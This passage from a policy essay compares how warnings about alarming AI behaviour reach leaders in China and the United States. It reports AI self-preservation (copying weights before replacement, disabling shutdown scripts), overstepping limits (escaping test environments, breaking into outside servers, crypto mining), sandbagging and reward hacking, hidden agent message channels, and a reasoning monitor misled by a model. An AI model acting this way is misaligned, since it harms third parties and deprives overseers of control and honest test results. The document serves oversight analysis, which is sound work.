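| Relatively major | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| Ordinary | Fewer | Less |

An incident can also qualify on other criteria, such as how many hours a vital system was down, how many people lost water or power, or how often people viewed illegal material that hackers posted on a website. These criteria measure damage, so none of them covers an early warning, such as a model doing something its developers cannot explain.

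The first report must describe the system affected, the damage, the steps taken and the likely cause. The operator must then submit a fuller report within 30 days after the incident ends. An operator who reports late, leaves things out, lies or conceals an incident faces heavier punishment if serious harm results. An operator who took reasonable precautions, reported as required and limited the damage may get a lighter penalty or none.

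In the engineer's rule, this raises P, the penalty for concealment, and lowers c, the cost of reporting. It resembles Levitt and Snyder's best contract, which pays more for an admitted failure than for a hidden one. Since January 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to ten million yuan for a company and one million for the people responsible when a breach of network security duties has especially serious consequences.

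The reporting requirement's weakness is that operators grade their own incidents. Wuhan's officials could keep the patient count low by deciding who counted as a case, and a laboratory can similarly avoid having to report an incident by grading it as ordinary. If the incident turns out to have been major, the laboratory can say that it looked smaller in the first hour, which will often be true.

### What the AI rules cover

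Developers must submit a safety assessment to the regulator before offering a generative AI model to the public, so the state does receive test results. TC260's standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, which concern banned political content, discrimination, business misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on these risks. A model could pass all of these questions even if it had altered its own test and lied about it.

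Enforcement follows similar priorities. It increased during 2026, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to requirements for labeling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries.

In September 2025 TC260 published a voluntary guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The guide divides incidents into three types and four grades of severity, and it does not explicitly cover risks specific to frontier AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The revised Cybersecurity Law includes its first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, but does not require developers to report anything.

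Rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, come closer to the engineer's problem. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and that list "operational loss of control" among the risks. As The Straits Times describes them, the guidelines are about a developer's own ability to handle such behavior.

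TC260 has gone furthest in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it writes under the CAC's direction and has updated every September since 2024. The 2024 edition already included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition, which also treated the danger as a future one, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

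TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that today's models, in pursuing a goal, may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' commands. Its boxed examples include models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that recognized they were being evaluated and then deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done, and models that broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework adds that such behavior could undermine both human intervention and the validity of safety tests.

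The rewritten test would fit this passage easily. An engineer trying to convince a skeptical superior could now point to an official document that describes her problem. This raises q, the probability her superior assigns to the alarm being real, and makes it harder to dismiss her as overly influenced by foreign news.

She could not use the framework to show that he has to pass the report on, because it is non-binding guidance. Regulators can still judge a company against it, Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television in an interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Ignoring it might therefore count against a laboratory later.

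The framework's principles call for a system of laws, monitoring, risk alerts and emergency response, and divide the work among developers, service providers, users, the government and the public. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, puts the main responsibility on companies, which should have internal procedures that can find, locate and deal with problems. An official at a CAC research academy told the broadcaster that companies' self-assessments would be combined with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. A manager at the CAC's own data and technology center acknowledged that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking.

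Spot checks would be the most useful part for a ruler, provided the inspectors chose what to look at. An industry representative in the same account proposed that associations send notices of incidents to customers and security firms. This would spread warnings within the industry, which helps other laboratories but doesn't necessarily inform the central authorities.

The drafters also want regulators to let developers make and correct mistakes, particularly in supervised trials known as sandboxes. If regulators extended that tolerance to an institute that reported its own deceptive model, c would fall. Officials would have to see regulators do this a few times before they relied on it.

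By comparison, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a reporting procedure written specifically for AI. Companies that sign it must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, give updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The report must explain the model's part in the chain of events. These deadlines are much longer than the CAC's, and they also apply only after an incident has caused harm.

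### A model copies itself

Suppose the engineer's institute is testing an unreleased model on a closed network, and she asks it to free up space on a server. While doing so, the model finds a schedule for its own replacement and, without being asked, copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine on the same network. She finds the copy in the morning and deletes it. Nothing left the building, no service stopped, and the only loss was a few hours of computing time. Does the institute have to report this to anyone outside?

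The CAC's measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event in which human action, an attack, a security flaw, a fault in hardware or software, or a natural disaster harms a network, an information system or the data and applications on it, with adverse consequences for the country, society or the economy. A lawyer could argue that a model that copies itself has a software fault. But it is hard to show that the copying did harm, and harder to show that deleting a file had consequences for the economy.

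Even if the institute accepted that an incident had occurred, it would not have to report it. No personal data was lost and perhaps a few thousand yuan was wasted, so the incident would be graded ordinary, and the duty to report begins one grade higher.

The rules on generative AI do not help her either. The CAC's 2023 measures require a provider to report illegal content to the authorities, but they exempt research and development that the public cannot use. TC260's emergency guide is written for services, and this model is not yet a service. Framework 3.0 covers almost exactly what happened, but it is not binding.

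The remaining reporting requirements come from ethics review. Under rules in force since December 2023, institutions doing sensitive research must have an ethics committee and tell it when the ethical risks of an approved project change. A model copying itself arguably counts as such a change. The committee can suspend the work, and each March the institution files an annual report on the committee's activities with a national registry. Officials have since written ethics rules specifically for AI. The 2025 draft, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, promotes services such as risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the regulations that followed in 2026.

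The ethics committee is the only body with a reasonable legal claim to be told about the copy, and the institute appoints it. Its members would probably know the head of the institute and might work for him. If they mention the copy in the annual report, a registry in Beijing may receive a line about it up to fifteen months later.

Small changes to the facts would bring in other rules.

| Change to the example | Who must report |
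|---|---|
| The model copies itself to a rented outside server, and no one else is affected | Probably nobody |
| To make the copy, it uses an unknown flaw in software that the institute supplies to customers | The institute must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, but not what the model did |
| It breaks into a company and takes records on two million people | The company, within four hours, and probably the institute |
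| The model is already on sale and writes banned political text | The provider must report the text |

The first row is the most worrying, because a copy outside the developers' network could be the start of a loss of control. The software flaw in the second row is reportable because China's 2021 rules on such flaws define them clearly and require reports to a ministry. Nobody has yet written equivalent rules for conduct.

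The engineer may also report a failure voluntarily. The CAC runs a hotline, 12387, on which anyone can report a cybersecurity incident, and a call would bypass her team leader, her institute and the ministry. But the person who answers would be expecting a report of something like a hacked website, not an AI safety failure. If the program were classified, describing it on a public line could also be a crime.

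Zhang Linghan, another legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the system relies on researchers' ethics and on their timely reporting to the government. The example supports this view. In the engineer's rule, nearly all of the pressure to report has to come from r, which includes her conscience, because the law sets no penalty for not reporting a harmless copy. If the model later caused a disaster, investigators would probably find a penalty, as they did in Wuhan and Zhengzhou, but this could influence her only if she foresaw it on the morning she deleted the file.

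This could change. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law, and several groups of scholars have published drafts. A duty to report unexplained behavior in tests would be simple to add to one of these drafts, though hard to enforce without access to the logs.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Given how little the law requires, Chinese researchers have published a surprising amount about alarming model behavior, including cases much like the engineer's.

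Shanghai AI Lab, a public institute that builds general-purpose AI systems, is the closest publicly known equivalent to the laboratory of a state AI program. In 2025 its researchers published *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study of whether AI agents copy themselves without being told to. Earlier studies had mostly instructed a model to replicate and tested whether it could. The Shanghai team instead gave 21 models ordinary jobs, such as running an online service and adding or removing copies of themselves as traffic changed. Some scenarios put the agent under pressure, for example by threatening to shut it down.

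The researchers then counted how often an agent made more copies than the job needed and how many extra it made. More than half of the models scored above 0.5, the team's safety limit, on a combined risk score. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the agents had permission to start copies, unlike the model in the engineer's example.

The laboratory has since made broader assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates recent models for hacking, manipulation of people and other models, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Staff at a state-backed institute therefore do write about deceptive models under the institute's name, which is good evidence that the subject itself is not taboo. It is weaker evidence about the engineer, because the models came from many developers and the researchers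 were assigned to find hazards.

A December 2025 paper from a team linked to Alibaba is closer to her situation, because the team described its own model. The model, ROME, is an agent that writes and runs computer code. During training, it tried to reach parts of the internal network unrelated to its task, opened a connection to an outside computer, and diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

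The team found out when Alibaba's cloud firewall raised an alarm early one morning. They first treated it as an ordinary security problem, possibly an intruder or a badly configured server. When the alarms recurred, they checked the times against the training records and found that the alarms coincided with the agent running code. Like the air monitors, the firewall was run by a separate group for another purpose, in this case a different part of the company that used it to detect hackers.

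The incident takes up only a short passage in a long technical paper on how the developers built the agent, and outsiders took little notice until March 2026. As far as the paper shows, it did no harm outside the company. It would probably have been classed as ordinary under the CAC's measures, so the developers seem to have published something they had no obligation to report to the government. They risked little by doing so, since they had already tightened their safeguards and could present the incident as a problem found and dealt with.

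Companies also disclose hazards by delaying a product. In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as American systems. Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and modify them, and published weights can't be recalled. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found the official advice on dangerous open models limited, since TC260 proposed little beyond better assessment of flaws that spread from them.

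On the day of the launch, Z.ai also opened a website listing security flaws that its models had found in other people's software. It claimed more than 2,400, over a thousand of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay had a downside for the company, so it deserves some credit as a signal. But a hacking model is dangerous because it does what users ask, and a company can take some pride in warning that its model is too capable. It is harder for a company to say in a launch announcement that its model lied to it.

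Moonshot launched Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference. In August, the model got around the restrictions of a testing environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. The incident was reported by foreign testers, who could examine the model because it was available outside China.

Concordia AI provides a check from inside China through a monitoring platform that runs the same tests on leading models from several countries and publishes scores for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The August update found that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the summaries in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The platform can test a model without the developer's cooperation,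 but only if the model has been released, so it could not test the copy on the closed network.

### What stays inside

These disclosures are exceptions. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the company had published something about safety, but no result tied to the particular model.

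The count may make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, includes years when hardly anyone published such results, and cannot include private tests. Companies must have run at least the content tests that the regulator requires before public release. But an outside reader cannot tell a model that passed a test for deception from one that was never tested for it.

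Several companies have promised more. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and its partners published safety commitments for Chinese AI firms that included guarding against frontier risks. The academy said it would follow up with signatories through disclosure and testing, according to the technology site IT之家. The SemiAnalysis figures, from more than a year later, suggest slow progress. More encouragingly, ByteDance has a new safety department, and DeepSeek has worked on ways to stop agents from earning credit by cheating on a task, as the engineer's model did when it rewrote its test.

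Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety more as an obligation to the regulator than as research worth pursuing for itself. A laboratory with that attitude will test for what the regulator asks about. Some people interviewed in Shanghai also blamed American limits on chip sales, which leave less computing power for tests. Both this attitude and the lack of computing power would weaken the first of the seven links, since an engineer cannot report a behavior that nobody looked for. A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, argues that Beijing would gain from binding rules at least as strong as California's, partly because foreign governments would then take its appeals for cooperation more seriously.

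Publishing also differs from upward reporting. Researchers write a paper for other researchers, usually months after the events it describes. They choose what goes in it, and their managers have presumably approved it. The safest hazards to publish are those that the team has already fixed, that other companies' models share, or that make the team look skillful. The center would most need to hear about an unexplained behavior in an important model shortly before release, which has none of these advantages. The ROME paper shows that some teams will describe an embarrassing incident anyway, but nobody can say how many others decided against it.

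There is no public record of a Chinese laboratory privately warning the government that one of its own models was behaving alarmingly, though a company could have warned the CAC without outsiders knowing. It is also unclear how Xi came to speak of loss of control. He may have heard about it from advisers who read the research or from officials preparing for talks with Washington, and neither would have needed a report from inside a Chinese laboratory.

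Framework 3.0 gives examples of models that resist shutdown, underperform on purpose and break into outside systems. TC260 introduces them with the phrase "according to industry reports", and all of them closely resemble incidents that American researchers and companies had already made public. TC260 may have had Chinese cases and left them out, but the examples suggest that the officials responsible for AI safety in Beijing learned what models can do much as everyone else did, by reading about it, and that a good part of what they read came from abroad.

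## How bad news travels in the United States and its AI companies

In 2026 American AI companies published several accounts of their models escaping from tests, and in at least one case the company's staff had expected problems. A free press and independent courts therefore do not ensure that an engineer's warning reaches the company's leaders. American cases help separate the effects of dictatorship from those of hierarchy, which every large organization has. Martínez's night-light estimates suggest that the type of government matters for published growth figures, but those figures are a different kind of information from an engineer's warning.

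### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger would be far colder than any before it. Cold rubber stiffens and may not seal in time to hold back hot gas. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, had warned in a 1985 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that the company could lose a flight unless a dedicated team fixed the joint.

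That night Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. They recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had the worst leak. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. The general manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch without giving any working engineer a vote.

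Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

Two more levels of NASA management had to approve the launch. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, knew about the argument, but they did not tell the shuttle program's manager in Houston or the senior official in Washington. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known. The commission also found that NASA had played down the joint's problems in briefings and reports as those problems got worse.

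The sociologist Diane Vaughan took a different view of the managers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), finding that they had broken no rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle returned with slightly damaged seals, engineers and managers together had revised how much damage they considered acceptable, which she called the normalization of deviance. By 1986 a leak no longer alarmed them. Mulloy said he had considered the matter settled at his level, and nothing required him to report a disagreement that the contractor had withdrawn.

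In terms of the engineer's rule, the commission's account is mostly about c, what a person loses by passing on bad news, and Vaughan's is mostly about q, the chance that the alarm is real. Both could be right. The commission's account may fit Mason, who had a customer to keep, and Vaughan's may fit Mulloy, who may not have believed the warning.

The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on two flights with leaks, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The commission later compared all the earlier flights. Heat had damaged the seals on all 4 flights launched below 66°F, but on only 3 of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Thiokol had the data for this comparison that night, but nobody had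 made it.

### What happened to the engineers afterward

McDonald stood up at a closed hearing of the commission and revealed that Thiokol had opposed the launch. Thiokol then took away much of his job, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly also testified. Some colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, recalled years later that the astronaut Sally Ride had quietly handed him a NASA document showing how O-rings stiffened in the cold. Ride was also on the commission but preferred that someone else raise the subject.

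Americans who spoke up also suffered for it, but they could speak to people whom neither NASA nor Thiokol controlled. The commission published its findings in June 1986, less than five months after the accident, whereas the Soviet letters about Chernobyl's control rods became public only in the early 1990s.

Publicity about the Challenger accident did not permanently fix internal reporting at NASA. In 2003, engineers feared that a piece of foam had damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia in flight and asked for pictures of the wing. Managers did not pursue the request, and another seven astronauts died. The investigating board found that many of the habits behind the Challenger accident remained.

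A safety warning about Boeing's 737 MAX also failed to reach the regulator. Software on the plane could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor, a danger a Boeing engineer had asked about in 2015. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a company test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator, which he considered catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated some of its safety work to Boeing employees, and four of them knew about the pilot's result but did not tell the agency. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator, which had not approved the design and had no American manufacturer to protect, grounded the plane two days before the FAA did.

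### What OpenAI's staff saw

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to complete a test of hacking skill. Readers can trace the warnings through OpenAI's technical report, press coverage of it and a later investigation by The New York Times.

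| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees email top executives that OpenAI is not monitoring its newest models properly during tests |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a software tool as an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security monitor raises an alarm about the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue |
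| July 11 to 13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this |

The May and June entries come from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), and the July dates from Fortune (2026).

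The emails reached executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times report, in which executives told the two employees that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. The executives had the warning and put the schedule first, so this was not a case of the dictator's information problem.

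The agent's message board fits the information problem better. OpenAI staff knew about it a month before the June 27 alarm, and it is unclear why they did not tell the executives in charge of security. When the alarm came, the on-call staff could explain it and were supposed to keep a test running. OpenAI then took 23 days to work out what its agents had done. It first heard of the break-in from the victim, much as the head of China's CDC learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a leaked notice.

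OpenAI went public within a day of getting the evidence. In August it conceded that it could have responded sooner to early signals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded this sort of conduct. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned credit for finishing the task, so anyone reading only the scores would have seen a success.

The news site 凤凰网 summarized the Times investigation for Chinese readers the next morning in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). It added that, according to employees, OpenAI's president and its head of information security made many of the daily safety decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If that is accurate, a warning that reached those two might not have reached Altman, who could overrule them.

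### How Anthropic found its four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. The company suspended all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it notified the victims it could reach, and on July 30 it published its account. A fourth incident became known in August.

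| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems installed | July |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realized the company was real | July |
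| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | August |

In every case the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open in an outside firm's test environment. Nobody seems to have suppressed a warning, because nobody had noticed anything to warn about. The failure was at the first of the seven links. The fourth incident happened in January, and its record sat in the files for about seven months. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

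Anthropic began its search because of a competitor's public admission, which served much the same role as the patient in Thailand did for Wuhan. Staff found the fourth case while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer reading, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

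Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this in September, after closer study found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was real, it usually carried on. The first account was more flattering to the company, though Anthropic attributes it to haste, and it would have been the only account if nobody had gone back to check.

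One of the tools that Anthropic tried on the old records shows a risk of replacing human informants with AI. The tool, a monitor that reads a model's stated reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was a simulation and nobody was being harmed.

Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered outside systems during tests, as 凤凰网 and Sabin report. That four companies admitted similar incidents within about two months suggests that the first admission made the others easier, since a company looks less careless when others have admitted the same failure. The disclosures were voluntary, however, and each company wrote its own. The British government's AI Security Institute provided an outside check when it reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions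 on the live internet during the institute's own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

### Quitting, signing and getting fired

American engineers can also leave and explain why. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at above 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan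 for making superintelligent AI safe.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 product launches, resigned in early October and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and wanted AI labs to be as careful as nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safeguards.

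In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to back an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Each person risked little by signing alongside a thousand others. But the letter, like Coxon's post, was about the direction of the whole industry, and outsiders could not learn from any of these statements what a particular model had done.

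Employees who discuss such details take a larger risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and on October 9 accused them of a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and the three warned that the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak openly.

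Outsiders and most OpenAI employees cannot tell who is right. As with the officials dismissed after Wuhan, the lesson people draw depends on what they think the punishment was for. An engineer who suspects that Korbak lost his job for talking to an evaluator will estimate a higher c, even if OpenAI's account is true.

Unlike their counterparts in Wuhan, the three were able to publish a letter, and 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that the lawmakers also complained that an earlier reply from OpenAI had left out the two employees' warnings. Journalists had supplied the missing information.

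Courts can compel companies to disclose information. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have told it to preserve documents. In November California sued the company, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such legal action raises d in the engineer's rule, since a manager who ignored an email may later have to explain why under oath. It could also lead companies to write less down, and a laboratory that sees a competitor's candid report used as evidence may publish a vaguer one.

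### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and is the main American law written for people in the engineer's position. It forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against staff who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee each month what they are doing about her report, and share such reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, which gives staff a bypass channel to the top of the company.

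| Whom the employee tells | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| A superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist, or the public | No |

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who happens to find the log file may have to rely on older, more general laws. To be protected, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic, which is hard to establish from one rewritten test.

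SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This definition comes closer to covering alarming model behavior than any binding rule in China. But the company still decides whether the deception shows a materially greater risk, much as a Chinese operator grades its own incidents.

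No federal law offers the same protection nationwide. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or dangers to regulators, Congress or their own superiors. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make them give up these rights. The bill has not become law. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman were asking him for a voluntary promise not to fire whistleblowers.

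### If the American program were secret

The comparison so far is unfair in one respect, because it sets American companies, which sell products to the public and whose staff can post on X, against a Chinese state program that would probably be classified. A classified American program would also lose many of the outside routes for bad news. An engineer who described the log file to a reporter could go to prison. She could not explain her resignation without clearing the text with the government, and the government could ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit that threatened to reveal state secrets. On this view, openness explains much of the difference that seems to come from democracy.

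History gives the objection a good deal of support. In December 1949 the American government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, in a secret experiment. People living downwind learned of it in 1986. The secret lasted through eight presidencies, despite a free press and regular elections. Secrecy need not prevent frank internal reporting, since the Chinese weapons program under Zhou Enlai was also secret and its engineers apparently reported problems frankly. But when internal reporting fails, secrecy removes the chance for the press or the public to catch the problem.

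An example with invented numbers illustrates how much that second chance could help. If a warning must pass through seven links, and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, 21 percent of warnings get through. Suppose there are also three independent outside routes, such as the press, the courts and Congress, and each catches one in five of the warnings that the chain loses. About 60 percent of warnings then get through. If secrecy closes two of the three routes, the total falls to about 37 percent. In this example, the remaining route accounts for the whole difference between the American program and a Chinese one with the same chain but no outside routes.

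In the United States, bad news can get around an agency's chain of command through inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, and through Congress. An employee of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The president cannot dismiss the committees' members, some of whom belong to the opposing party. China's Party inspectors can also bypass a ministry, but they answer to the same leadership as the ministry.

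The whistleblower procedure worked, with difficulty, in 2019. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it, but the inspector general told Congress that it existed, and it became public about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring. In January 2025 he removed about 17 other inspectors general, and a federal judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who expects the same treatment has to weigh the risk to his own job when deciding whether to pass on a complaint.

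Official channels do not always protect the people who use them. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine complaints about a wasteful surveillance project, and the resulting report largely supported the critics. Drake also spoke to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped the main charges a year later, but by then he had lost his career.

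Members of Congress may not understand what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that secrecy rules kept him from consulting anyone who was, and the program continued. A senator who learned in a secret briefing that an AI model had rewritten its test would have the same problem unless he could bring someone who knew how to read the log.

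## An alarming test result in a state AI program

In a Chinese state program, the country's leader would be unable to read the log, and most of the people who could explain it to him would work for the program. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The central leadership has given a frontier model to an institute under a ministry and classified the work. It wants the model to be finding security flaws in the country's power and telephone networks by October 1, China's National Day.

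Observers disagree about how likely Beijing is to keep a powerful model for itself. *China's Mythos Moment*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in July 2026, asked what would happen to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Four contributors put the chance that it would stay inside laboratories and ministries at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, pointed to the secrecy around China's early nuclear weapons work and argued that a model is easier to hide than a factory. She thought Beijing might have to absorb part of an existing company because China has few star AI researchers.

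In August an engineer at the institute gives the model 100 hacking exercises. According to the instructions, any model that solves more than half will be retrained to remove the skill. It solves 31. She suspects that the instructions confused it, deletes the sentence about retraining, and runs the exercises again. The model, which has no memory of the first run, solves 68. In two transcripts from the first run, its written reasoning mentions the threshold.

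Real models have deliberately underperformed, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing abilities.

### Why the engineer cannot be sure

The gap between 31 and 68 is too wide to be chance, but the model may not have been hiding anything. Its training may have taught it to hold back whenever the instructions hint that hacking is unwelcome, which is the caution its developers wanted. Or the extra sentence may have disrupted its performance, as small changes in wording sometimes do.

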